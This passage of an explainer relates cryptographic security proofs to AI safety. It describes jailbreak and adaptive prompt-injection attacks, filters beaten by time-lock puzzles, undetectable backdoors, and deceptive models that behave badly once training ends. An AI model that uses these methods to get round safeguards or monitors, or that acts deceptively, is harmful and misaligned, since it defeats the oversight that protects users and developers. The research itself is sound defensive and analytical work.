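Nobody had found a new way to attack NMAC during the dispute, so the last row stayed the same and only the guaranteed minimum changed. But 2²² is about four million messages, which a busy server might send in a day.

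Koblitz and Menezes called the problem a fundamental flaw. Bernstein quotes Lindell's reply that there was no flaw at all, because the proof was in the non-uniform model, which Koblitz and Menezes seemed not to know. Bellare also objected to the word "flaw". He told Koblitz that concrete security is inherently non-uniform and that he had expected readers to know this. It is non-uniform because a concrete definition covers every program that runs within a given time, including programs with a useful string built in, even if nobody has written them.

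Lindell was right that the theorem was correct, but the numbers didn't follow from it, as Koblitz and Menezes had argued. Bellare accepted in 2014 that his estimates had been too optimistic and wrote that he didn't know what to assume about f against non-uniform attackers. He also reported that Krzysztof Pietrzak had disproved an improved bound that Koblitz and Menezes had claimed. In *Response to Crypto 2014 Paper by Gaži, Pietrzak, and Rybár* (2014), Koblitz and Menezes complained that Pietrzak and his co-authors hadn't credited them with an earlier, very similar result.

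A reduction shows that if no adversary of a certain kind can solve the problem, then none of that kind can break the scheme. Allowing stronger adversaries strengthens both the assumption and the conclusion, so neither the original theorem nor the new one implies the other. There is also less evidence for the stronger assumption, since people who test f try attacks they can actually carry out. The common belief behind the quarrel, that a proof against a stronger adversary is always a better proof, would be true if the proofs made no assumptions. Goldwasser had written in 1990 that the most meaningful proofs are those against the most powerful adversary, including a non-uniform one.

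The designers of a signature scheme called WOTS-PRF made a similar mistake. They argued that one factor in their tightness gap was at most 2⁶³, but their argument relied on an attack that nobody could construct. Later analysis put the factor at about 2⁴¹⁶.

### Who pays for the preparation?

Non-uniform models have a practical defence. *Non-Uniform Bounds in the Random-Permutation, Ideal-Cipher, and Generic-Group Models*, a 2018 talk, points out that real systems have a fixed key length, and a dedicated attacker may do a lot of computation in advance to speed up the attack. A non-uniform adversary represents such an attacker, and its built-in information represents the results of that computation. For example, a thief who has already hashed a billion common passwords can look up a stolen hash almost instantly.

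The standard definition of security counts the time to run an attack and the length of its program, but not the work of finding it. Bernstein and Lange (2013), in *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete*, showed that this can make a system look much weaker than it is in practice. Cryptographers then expected an attack on P-256, the elliptic curve that Bluetooth uses, to take about 2¹²⁸ steps. Bernstein and Lange described one that takes about 2⁸⁶ steps using a precomputed table, so the definition gives P-256 a security level of only about 2⁸⁶. But computing the table takes about 2¹⁷⁰ steps, so any real attacker would do better without it. Even if the attacker used the same table against 2⁴⁰ victims, the work of computing it would come to about 2¹³⁰ steps for each.

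Overestimating the attacker can make a system less secure. Bernstein and Lange, who call it a fallacy to assume otherwise, give the example of someone who uses the signature scheme DSA and can't accept slower signatures. DSA has two parameters, p and q. The usual sizes, 3,072 bits for p and 256 for q, were thought to give about 2¹²⁸ security against attackers who do their own preparation. Under the standard definition, q gives only about 2⁸⁵. A user who trusts that definition will raise q to about 330 bits and, to keep the same speed, cut p to about 2,705. This change raises security to 2¹¹⁰ by the standard definition but lowers it by several bits against real attackers.

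They recommend changing the definition to count only attacks that someone could construct, and to measure each attack by chip area multiplied by running time, which accounts for the hardware needed to store enormous tables. By that measure, precomputation gives almost no advantage against P-256. They advise against going back to asymptotic definitions, which describe infinite families of schemes and can't be used to state the strength of a single cipher.

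### Many users

A security proof often covers only one user, while a real attacker may settle for any user's account. If each of n users has a small risk ε of being compromised, the chance that at least one of them is compromised is at most nε, and close to nε if the risks are independent and nε is small. With a million users and a one-in-a-billion risk for each, the overall risk is about one in a thousand.

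The same factor appears as a tightness gap. To turn an attack on n users into an attack on one particular user, the reduction puts that user at a random position among the n. It succeeds only if the attacker breaks the user at that position, which happens one time in n.

In his 2012 talk, Menezes described an attack on message authentication that exploits the gap. Suppose 2²⁰ users have 80-bit keys. The attacker gets each user to tag the same message, then computes that message's tag under one guessed key after another. Each guess could match any of about a million users' keys, so finding some user's key takes about 2⁶⁰ guesses instead of 2⁸⁰. In *Another look at tightness* (2012), Chatterjee, Menezes and Sarkar found similar shortfalls in protocols for network authentication and for combining many tags into one.

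This attack fails if each message includes a string unique to the people communicating, because the attacker can no longer compare one guess with everyone's tags. The proof for the repaired scheme still has a gap of n. Someone reading only the proofs would see almost no difference between the two schemes, although only the original has this practical weakness.

### From users to runs of an AI model

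For an AI model, the relevant number may be how many times people run it. If a model fails once in a million runs, a billion runs will produce about a thousand failures on average, even if the failures come in clusters. Keeping the chance of any failure in a billion independent runs below about 1% would require a failure rate below one in 100 billion. Showing this by testing alone, with 95% confidence, would take about 300 billion runs without a failure.

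Long tasks multiply the risk in the same way. An agent that makes a serious mistake in one step out of 10,000 has about a 10% chance of making one during a task of 1,000 steps. The same agent may therefore seem much safer if its developer reports the rate per step rather than per task.

The comparison with users and keys is imperfect because people who use the same AI model share its weights, while people who use HMAC have different keys. An attacker who finds one HMAC key can't forge everyone else's messages, but a jailbreak that someone discovers through one account will often work through the others. After the first success, the attacker can repeat the attack without facing the one-in-a-million odds again.

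### Measuring the cost of an attack on a safeguard

Alignment researchers have begun to measure how much work it takes to defeat a safeguard. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic tested filters that check a model's inputs and outputs. People searched for an estimated 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get the model to answer a whole set of forbidden questions. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a version that refused fewer harmless requests. After about 3,700 combined hours, four people had passed all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

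Experts at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model, and more than seven hours in another released six months later (*Frontier AI Trends Report*, 2025). But they found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested.

These hours are upper bounds on the effort an attack requires, as is the best known attack on NMAC, and a better attacker may need much less. Even the 3,000 hours without a success are only evidence about the people who tried and the methods they used. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026), Davies and colleagues at the institute described a program that defeated Constitutional Classifiers. It finds universal jailbreaks automatically, using only whether the filter flagged each attempt, so human hours no longer measure the effort such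 an attack takes. The program triggers many flags while it searches, though, and a developer might catch it by looking for patterns across many conversations.

Bernstein and Lange's question about who does the preparatory work also applies here. The institute's seven hours are the time it took to find a jailbreak. Using it may take a minute, and the person who finds it can publish it. It is therefore reasonable to assume that attackers start with a working jailbreak, unlike a table that takes 2¹⁷⁰ steps to compute.

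Christiano's model that misbehaves when it sees the factors of RSA-2048 is closer to the P-256 case. A non-uniform tester would have the factors built in and expose the model at once, which no real tester can do. The developer therefore can't correctly claim that no input makes the model misbehave, but may be able to claim that nobody can currently find such an input. Which claim the developer needs depends on whether the factors could turn up while the model is in use.

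### How risk grows with attempts

If each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of success, an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and about a 63% chance in 1,000.

Real attempts don't follow this pattern exactly, because some requests are much harder to get past a safeguard than others. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), Hughes, Price and colleagues repeatedly made random changes to harmful requests, such as shuffling letters or changing capitals, until the model complied. With 10,000 variations per request, GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, complied with 89% of the requests. The success rate S followed a curve in which −log S shrinks by about the same factor with each tenfold increase in attempts. For example, if S is 10% after ten attempts and 30% after 100, the curve predicts 53% after 1,000 and 72% after 10,000.

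Such a curve helps a developer decide how many attempts to allow before suspending an account. It describes only one method of attack, though, and attackers who learn from each refusal may do much better than those who shuffle letters.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues tried to predict behaviour too rare to appear in tests. For each of many test queries, they estimated the probability that the model would respond harmfully. The highest probability in a set of queries rises as the set grows, because a larger set is more likely to contain an unusually dangerous query. They measured this trend on small sets and used it to forecast the risk from up to a thousand times as many queries. In a simplified example, the riskiest of 1,000 queries has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, and this chance rises tenfold with every tenfold increase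 in queries. The riskiest of a million queries would then have a one-in-a-thousand chance.

This forecast is more informative than a test in which nothing went wrong, but it isn't a bound either. It assumes that future queries resemble the test queries and that the trend continues beyond the range where anyone has checked. An attacker who deliberately chooses queries violates the first assumption, and a hidden trigger like the one in Christiano's model violates the second.

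## Reading what has been proved about AI systems

Researchers have proved several theorems about AI systems, mostly with methods from cryptography. People often repeat the conclusions without the conditions they depend on. To use one of these results, we need to know who the adversary is, what the proof assumes, and whether it covers every model or only shows that a model with the problem exists.

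### Filters that run faster than the model

Developers often put a filter, usually a smaller model that needs less compute, in front of a chatbot to reject harmful requests. Ball, Gluch and colleagues proved in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026) that for some models no such filter can work. The adversary is an ordinary user who shares no secret with the model. The filter's designers may query the model while they build the filter, but the filter has no access to the model's internals and runs much faster than the model.

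The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. Such a puzzle hides a message that anyone can recover, but only after a set amount of computation. In a design from 1996, the solver squares a number many times in a row, each time keeping the remainder after division by n, a product of two primes. With n = 77, squaring 2 ten times gives 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. Whoever made the puzzle knows that 77 = 7 × 11 and can take a shortcut. The powers of 2 repeat after (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 steps, and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves the remainder 4 when divided by 60, so the answer is 2⁴ = 16. Cryptographers believe that nobody else can take the shortcut when the primes are large. Extra computers don't help, because each squaring needs the previous result.

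The argument has four steps:

1. Take any program that writes varied, innocent prompts. It uses random numbers to choose its words.
2. Replace those numbers with a time-lock puzzle that contains a harmful request. A suitable puzzle looks random to anyone without the time to solve it.
3. A fast filter that could tell the resulting prompts from innocent ones could also tell a puzzle from random numbers, which contradicts the assumption.
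4. Construct a model that recovers the numbers from the prompt, solves the puzzle and follows the request.

The last step limits the result, because Ball and colleagues built the model for the purpose. They argue that an outside body that cannot inspect models needs a filter that works for all of them, so one counterexample is enough. This supports their recommendation that auditors should have access to a model's weights. But a developer filtering its own model only needs a filter that works for that model, and the theorem doesn't show that the developer's model behaves like the constructed one. The theorem also doesn't cover filters with as much computing power as the model. *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes*, in Quanta Magazine, is therefore too strong a title, although the difference in computing power seems to matter in practice. In small experiments by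 Ball and colleagues, requests that took some work to read usually got past two real filters more often than plain requests did.

A filter can also check the model's answers, but Ball and colleagues proved that this can fail even if the filter runs for longer than the model. They assume that harm can be judged only through a process in the outside world that takes far longer than the model or the filter can run. The constructed model hides harmful content in a puzzle that only this process runs long enough to solve. A more ordinary example of hidden harm is a business plan that subtly recommends dropping certain kinds of client. They construct the measure of harm together with the model, so the proof doesn't apply to harm that a filter can recognise. They acknowledge that an output filter is trivial to build for such harm.

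Another of their theorems covers filters that rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them. It relies on watermarks (hidden statistical signals in text) that survive the filter's edits, so it doesn't cover a filter that rewrites prompts heavily enough to destroy the signal.

### Backdoors from an untrusted supplier

A bank might pay another company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) treat that company as the adversary. It wants to deliver a model that passes every check but contains a backdoor, so it can sell applicants a tiny change to their details that guarantees approval.

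In one version, the bank can only query the model. The company makes the model check the small details of an application for a valid digital signature, which only someone with the company's key can produce. This works for any kind of model. If nobody can forge signatures, the bank cannot find an input that exposes the backdoor, just as a tester cannot trigger the model that responds only to the factors of RSA-2048. A bank that could read the code might notice the signature check, though.

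In the stronger version, the bank sees everything, including the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training. The proof covers Random Fourier Features, a fairly simple learning method that passes data through many randomly chosen waves. The company follows the method exactly, but chooses the "random" waves so that one secret change to an input shifts them all by about half a cycle, which reverses the sign of every wave and therefore the model's answer. Detecting the pattern is at least as hard as solving certain general lattice problems, not the structured ones that Anthropic attacked in November.

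A buyer therefore cannot rule out a backdoor by inspecting a finished model. A buyer also cannot certify that a model resists small malicious changes to its inputs, because a model that can be attacked on every input may look exactly like a robust one. However, nobody has proved the stronger version for large language models, and it assumes that the company controls the random numbers. The bank could supply these numbers itself and demand proof that the company used them, but this helps only if the bank already knows how to train the model and is just buying computing power.

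Goldwasser and colleagues found the other defences less reliable. The signature backdoor can survive further training, and adding random noise to inputs helps only if the bank knows roughly how large the secret change is.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of handwashing, which removes germs you cannot see, to explain how a buyer might remove a backdoor without detecting it.

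Suppose a program should add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by 1,000, but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To find 20 + 30, a user can pick a random number, say 417, and have the program calculate 20 + 417, which is 437, and 30 − 417, which leaves a remainder of 613. The program then adds 437 and 613, which gives 50. It never has to add 20 and 30, so an error planted in its answer to 20 + 30 makes no difference. All three answers are right with probability 0.85³, or about 61%. After 101 attempts with different random numbers, the majority answer is wrong only about 1% of the time.

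In the theorems, the adversary may build the model in any way and choose which input to attack. The theorems do assume that the correct answers follow a simple enough pattern, such as being close to a linear function of the input. Nobody knows of such a pattern in good answers to open-ended questions. The repaired model is also accurate only on average, so the buyer learns that the adversary no longer controls the answer to a particular input, but not that the answer is right.

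### When a defender can recognise the trigger

A defender could also check each input as it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied this at ARC through a game:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses how inputs are distributed and picks a normal function from an agreed class.
2. Chance selects one input as the trigger.
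3. The attacker picks a backdoored function from the same class. It must give a different answer on the trigger, but may differ from the normal function on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the normal function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to say which.

If the attacker could choose the trigger, defence would be impossible, because the attacker could take two functions that differ on one input and treat either one as normal and the other as backdoored.

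When the defender has unlimited computing power, the result depends on the class's VC dimension, d, which is the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every combination of yes-or-no answers. The defender can win with high confidence only if ε is much smaller than 1/d. In that case, the defender trains many new models on samples of the suspect function's answers and lets them vote on the input. Suppose d is 1,000 and ε is one in a million. If each sample contains 200,000 answers, it has at most a 20% chance of including one that the backdoor changed. With enough votes, the defender wins about 98.5% of the time.

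A defender with limited computing power may be unable to do noticeably better than guessing when an attacker changes a single answer of a circuit made of simple logic gates. The proof assumes that one-way functions and secure ways of scrambling programs exist.

Defence is easy for decision trees, which answer a question by checking one input bit after another until they reach a leaf. If the trigger reaches a leaf at depth k in the normal tree and depth k* in the backdoored tree, the trees disagree on at least 2^−(k + k*) of all inputs, because every input that matches the bits on both paths gets the same two answers. If inputs are uniformly random and ε is below 2⁻⁶⁰, one of the depths must be greater than 30. Fewer than one random input in a million goes that deep in a normal tree with 1,000 leaves, so the defender can reject any input that goes deeper than 30. To do this, the defender only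 needs to check how the function reaches its answer on that input.

ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* applies the game to an AI that behaves well in training and badly when it detects that training is over. The aligned model corresponds to the normal function, the deceptive model to the backdoored function, and the training process to the attacker. The analogy fails for the trigger, which is random in the game but depends on the model's reasoning in a deceptive AI. ARC therefore doubts that voting would work, especially since newly trained models might become deceptive for the same reasons as the original. It is more hopeful about defences that, like the one for decision trees, examine how a model reaches an answer.

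Goldwasser and her colleagues had let the attacker choose the input but not the true pattern of answers, whereas ARC did the reverse. Neither group proved that a defender can win if the attacker chooses both.

### Claims that alignment is impossible

Some recent papers draw much broader conclusions. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) argues that safe machine learning is a logical contradiction. People use machine learning because they cannot list every rule, but Yao claims that making it safe requires examples that only a complete list could supply. Yao also gives five mathematical arguments, one of which is that checking that a model is safe is coNP-complete. Roughly, this means that a dangerous input can be confirmed quickly once found, but no known method can efficiently rule out such inputs for every model.

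Yao assumes a worst-case standard, under which a system is safe only if someone has proved that no input leads to catastrophe. Even under that standard, the conclusion is too strong, because some models are easy to check, such as a useless one that gives the same refusal to every request. Yao also argues that safe models take up zero volume in the space of possible models, but this doesn't show that they are hard to find. Whole numbers take up zero length on the number line, and people find them easily. Whether training finds a safe model depends on how it searches, as Pope argued about the space of possible minds. Finally, in claiming a contradiction, Yao overlooks that learning methods generalise, if imperfectly, beyond their examples.

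Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that even developers with a precise goal generally cannot guarantee that a complex system will meet it in open-ended use. The evidence includes a proof that verifying even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, which makes an efficient general method very unlikely. Großmann concedes that such results are worst-case and that restricted systems may be easier to verify. The claim that alignment is "not solvable" therefore means that no general procedure can certify it. Großmann also argues, without relying on these theorems, that human values don't define a single goal and that well-aligned systems could still cause harm together.

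### Whether training produces the hard cases

The usual reply to impossibility results is that the worst possible model may be nothing like the models that training produces. Engineers routinely solve logic puzzles with thousands of variables, even though the general problem is NP-complete. ARC thinks ordinary training is very unlikely to produce anything as precise as a cryptographically scrambled program. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) sums up the objection as "SGD is not a cryptographer", where SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the usual form of gradient descent.

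However, some problems are hard on average as well as in the worst case. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is true of Learning With Errors, the task of recovering a secret from random equations that each contain a small error. Regev's theorem links the difficulty of its typical instances to that of the hardest instances of certain lattice problems. The stronger backdoor of 2022 relies on a closely related problem being hard. If it is, the backdoor is hard to find in nearly every model that the dishonest company produces, not just in a few contrived ones.

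But this is an average over the company's secret choices, which honest training doesn't involve. A bank that distrusts its supplier should take the counter-reply seriously, but a developer worried about what its own training will produce still needs evidence about training.

Researchers look for deception with probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Haralambiev proved that if a model's trigger is as unpredictable as a certain cryptographic function, no efficient probe can detect it better than chance. In an experiment, two models were hostile to people who asked about losing weight. Probes detected at least 95% of the hostility in one model but almost none in the other, which had learned to justify its hostility as protecting people. This is a real weakness in the probes, but the theorem cannot explain it, because the trigger, a question about losing weight, is easy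 to recognise. Haralambiev accepts that nobody yet knows whether training ever finds triggers that are hard in the cryptographic sense.

ARC takes a middle position. Researchers cannot read most trained networks, so a trigger might go undetected even without cryptography. But a developer can watch all of training, whereas the defender in ARC's game sees only the finished function. In the proof about scrambled circuits, a defender who also had the attacker's secret key could easily find the trigger. ARC later planned to make use of the developer's access to training by recording a model's structure as it is trained.

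### Debate as an interactive proof

Other theorems show what people can achieve against an adversary. In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker verifier. Irving, Christiano and Amodei suggested in 2018 that two AI models could play opposing provers and a person could be the verifier. Suppose an answer depends on a million steps of reasoning. The models disagree about the answer, so they must disagree about the first half of the steps or the second. Halving the disputed part about 20 times leaves a single step for the person to judge.

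Irving and his colleagues proved that debate could in principle settle even problems that take an enormous amount of time to solve, but they assumed that both debaters had unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, removed this assumption for the honest debater, who can always win in polynomial time, even against a dishonest one with unlimited computing power. This requires the debaters to write out the whole argument, which may be extremely long, in steps that a person could judge.

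Without that requirement, a dishonest debater can obfuscate by splitting an easy question into, say, 1,000 difficult subclaims, one of which is false. Its opponent may know there is a flaw but be unable to find it. If the opponent challenges a subclaim at random, it has only a 0.1% chance of choosing the false one. This kind of obfuscation arose in earlier experiments without anyone designing it.

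Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules to prevent this. One model, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability. The prover must then choose a probability it considers too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If neither model can find the flaw, the estimator can give many subclaims low probabilities, and it wins because the prover cannot reliably show that any particular probability is unreasonable.

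The theorem shows that an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover and needs computing power comparable to the prover's. It also shows that an honest prover can always beat a dishonest estimator, but only if it has a stable argument made of subclaims that it can solve. An argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims have little effect on the conclusion. Suppose a conclusion requires 100 independent subclaims to be true. This argument is unstable because the conclusion has a 37% chance if each subclaim has a 99% chance, but a 90% chance if each has a 99.9% chance. If any 60 of the 100 subclaims were enough, the conclusion would be almost certain in both cases. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, which makes the protocol less useful but not less safe.

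According to a footnote in the July 2026 version, an earlier version had an error in its main theorem. The earlier definition of stability used conditional probabilities, while the corrected one uses the overall probability of each subclaim. Three of the authors found and fixed the mistake.

Even the corrected theorem doesn't show that debate will make an AI honest. The estimator's guarantee holds only on average over a chosen distribution of questions, so the prover may still win on a rare question. The theorem also defines human judgement as correct and assumes that training produces models that play the game well.

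### One prover and many spot checks

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate needs two equally able models, one of which must be truthful. They use a single, untrusted model instead. This works only if the conclusion is robust, meaning that it stays the same if a small fraction of the human judgements behind it change.

Suppose a conclusion depends on a million judgements and is correct as long as no more than 1% of them are wrong. A person checks 500 at random. If more than 1% are wrong, the chance of missing every error is below 0.7%. Otherwise, the conclusion is correct. The real protocols are more complicated, partly because later questions may depend on earlier answers, but the number of checks still depends mainly on the error rate that the conclusion can tolerate. Some protocols work against a prover with unlimited computing power, and others only against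 one that runs in polynomial time.

No protocol of this kind can cover every computation. Suppose the question is whether the number of "yes" judgements is even. One wrong judgement changes the answer, so the person would have to check them all. Looking for sabotage in a computer program can be similar, because a single bad line may make it unsafe.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Guaranteed Safe AI, an approach that David Dalrymple and colleagues set out in 2024, starts with a mathematical model of the world and a specification of what counts as safe. An AI must then supply a proof that its plan meets the specification in that model, or does so with high enough probability. A small, trusted program checks the proof and rejects any plan without a valid one, however hostile or clever the AI is.

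The guarantee depends on the world model and the specification. Suppose an AI proves that its plan for a power grid never overloads a line. If the world model leaves out how hot weather affects the lines, they may still fail, just as Bluetooth failed despite Lindell's proof. It may be possible to specify that a program never leaks a key or that a chip runs only approved software. But nobody knows how to specify which arrangements of the whole world are safe, or how to predict everything a large neural network will do. Proofs about infrastructure could still make attacks harder, but an AI might avoid the protected systems and build its own.

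### Security games for AI agents

Developers increasingly use permissions to limit what AI agents may do. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) defines a game like Shoup's to compare such methods. The adversary chooses the prompt. Depending on the version of the game, it may also see the model, query it, change its training data, or insert text into the material the model reads. The adversary wins if the model gives an invalid result. A valid result is correct, useful and harmless.

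Models also make mistakes when nobody is attacking them. If an agent gives valid results with probability at least p without an adversary, then

advantage = Pr[adversary gets an invalid result] − (1 − p)

For example, if p is 95% and an adversary gets an invalid result 25% of the time, its advantage is 20 percentage points. The game also excludes trivial wins, such as training a model to believe that elephants can fly and then asking whether they can.

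The main theorem concerns an agent made of two modules, one that proposes results and one that accepts or rejects them. If each module is secure for its own part of the definition of "valid", the agent is secure for the whole definition. The theorem doesn't provide a secure module to start with. Villa and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can write a program that decides whether a result is valid, so an adversary's advantage against a real, general-purpose agent can't be measured exactly. A developer would have to choose a narrower definition, such as never sending a file to an unapproved address.

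They also argue that a strict form of privacy makes learning impossible. Under this standard, an adversary cannot tell which of two items was in the training data. Suppose that swapping one item changes the adversary's chance of any particular observation by at most one in a billion. Swapping a million items then changes it by at most one in a thousand, so a model trained on a million pictures of cats would be almost indistinguishable from one trained on a million pictures of dogs. The argument doesn't rule out looser privacy limits. If each swap could change the probability by one in a thousand, the bound for a million swaps would exceed 1 and so would not limit the change at all.

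| Result | Adversary | Main assumption | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input filters | Any user | Time-lock puzzles exist, and the filter is much faster than the model | For some models, no filter works |
| Output filters | A model built to hide harm | Time-lock puzzles exist, and harm takes far longer to judge than the filter can run | For some models and measures of harm, no efficient filter works |
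| Signature backdoor | The company that trains the model | Nobody can forge signatures | Queries alone cannot reveal the backdoor |
| Random Fourier Features backdoor | The company that trains the model | Certain lattice problems are hard | Even full inspection cannot reveal the backdoor |
| Backdoor removal | The company, which also chooses the input to attack | Correct answers follow a simple pattern | The buyer can remove the backdoor without finding it |
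| ARC's game, unlimited defender | An attacker who cannot choose the trigger | The backdoor changes far fewer than 1/d of the answers | The defender can usually recognise the trigger |
| ARC's game, efficient defender | An attacker who cannot choose the trigger | One-way functions and secure scrambling exist | For general circuits, the defender can barely beat guessing |
| Doubly efficient debate | A dishonest debater with unlimited computing power | The debaters write out the full argument | The honest debater can win in polynomial time |
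| Prover-estimator debate | A dishonest prover or estimator | An honest prover has a stable argument; an honest estimator has computing power comparable to the prover's | An honest prover can win; an honest estimator wins on average |
| Single-prover proofs | One dishonest model | The conclusion survives a small fraction of wrong judgements | A person needs to check only a sample |
| Guaranteed Safe AI | The AI itself | The world model and specification are right | Approved plans meet the specification |
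| Two-module agents | An attacker with listed abilities | Each module is secure for its own part | The combination is secure for both parts |

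## Testing a technique with attackers who know how it works

Nobody has proved anything useful about most of the safeguards developers use, so people usually judge a safeguard by attacking it. The result depends heavily on the attacker. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the designers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

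### Who does the testing

The easiest test uses a fixed attack set, a list of malicious inputs written in advance. The designer runs the defended model on the list and reports the share of attacks that succeed. Anyone can repeat the test and compare defences, but a defence can do well just by recognising the kind of wording on the list.

An adaptive attacker knows how the defence works and uses the result of each attempt to improve the next. The assumption that attackers know the design follows Kerckhoffs's principle. The attacker is often a program that can make hundreds of attempts. A human red team adapts its attacks by hand, usually with fewer attempts but better ideas.

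Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether anyone could break each defence, not how long it would take. In their view, a defence that fails after a day on a cluster of commercially available chips doesn't offer the kind of security a cipher does.

### Twelve defences, tested again

Three of the 12 defences change the prompt, for example by repeating the user's request after any outside text. Three train the model on examples of attacks. Four are filters that look for signs of an attack. The other two rely on a secret. Data Sentinel, for example, prompts a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the incoming text, and flags the text as an attack if the model fails.

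Designers of such defences had mostly tested them against fixed sets of attacks, or against general-purpose attack programs that had little computing power and weren't adapted to the defence. MetaSecAlign's designers, for example, reported that attacks succeeded 2% of the time on AgentDojo, a collection of office and travel tasks for AI agents with ready-made prompt injections. Data Sentinel's designers did try some adaptive attacks, and reported that their defence detected almost all of them.

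Nasr and colleagues used two main automated attackers. One was a search program with up to 800 attempts at each task. The other was a language model that learned from its attempts, in 32 sessions of five attempts each. They tested only one defence with a method that requires full access to a model's internals. The table shows the search program's results for seven defences on AgentDojo, where the agents ran on two models from 2025.

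| Defence | Ready-made attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting (prompt) | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (prompt) | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
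| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON (secret) | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The other five defences did no better. Adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time against MetaSecAlign, 98% against RPO, and every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. They also evaded Data Sentinel every time, and the model then did the attacker's task about as well as it would have with no defence.

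The ready-made attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even when the model had no defence, so using it to test a defence on that model alone would have given a 0% attack success rate whether or not the defence did anything. Under adaptive search, PromptGuard made no difference and Spotlighting helped somewhat, although Nasr and colleagues expect that more attempts would have overcome GPT-5 Mini as well. PIGuard was the most effective defence on Gemini, but it also stopped the agent from finishing nearly half of the ordinary tasks it could otherwise do.

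Knowing the design helped the attacker. On another model, Llama 3.3 70B, the search program beat MELON 76% of the time without being told how MELON works, and 95% of the time with full knowledge of its paper and code. The attacker's ignorance of the design therefore protected MELON in about a fifth of cases.

People did better still. More than 500 competed for $20,000 in prizes, and each challenge was beaten by at least one of them. People as a group succeeded in all 29 scenarios that both they and the search program attempted, while the program succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the people because many of them tried each scenario, while the program had a single run. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program.

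In these results, a defence counts as broken if anyone succeeds once, even if very few attempts succeed. In one challenge with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of people's attempts succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. If attempts were independent, an attacker with ten tries would have a 69% chance of succeeding at least once without MELON and a 4% chance with it, and an attacker with 500 tries would have an 87% chance even with MELON. But these rates also depend on who took part and how hard they tried. In a PromptGuard challenge, attempts against one model succeeded more often with the filter (23.8%) than without it (9.3%).

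Nasr and colleagues left out defences that make an agent plan its actions before it reads any untrusted text. Injected text can't change such a plan, so their attacks would have failed in most of the scenarios. These defences suit only some tasks, because an agent often has to read something before it can decide what to do.

### Tests in 2026

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven defences on AgentDojo and recorded the most successful attack against each. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the average success rate of these best attacks rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On a Llama model, it rose by 11.5 percentage points.

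Adaptation may not explain the whole increase. The researchers ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases, but to save money they ran the adaptive ones on only 40, chosen because they were vulnerable. Running both kinds of attack on the same 40 cases would give a fairer comparison.

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) tested agents that browse websites for a user. The attackers control a pop-up that looks like an ordinary notice, such as a request to sign in again. An attack succeeds if the agent types into a fake sign-in form, grants a permission or downloads a malicious file. The attackers knew each defence's rules but not its weights, and had at most ten attempts per page. On average, they succeeded about 92% of the time, both against agents that see only screenshots and against agents that also get a list of the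 page's buttons and links.

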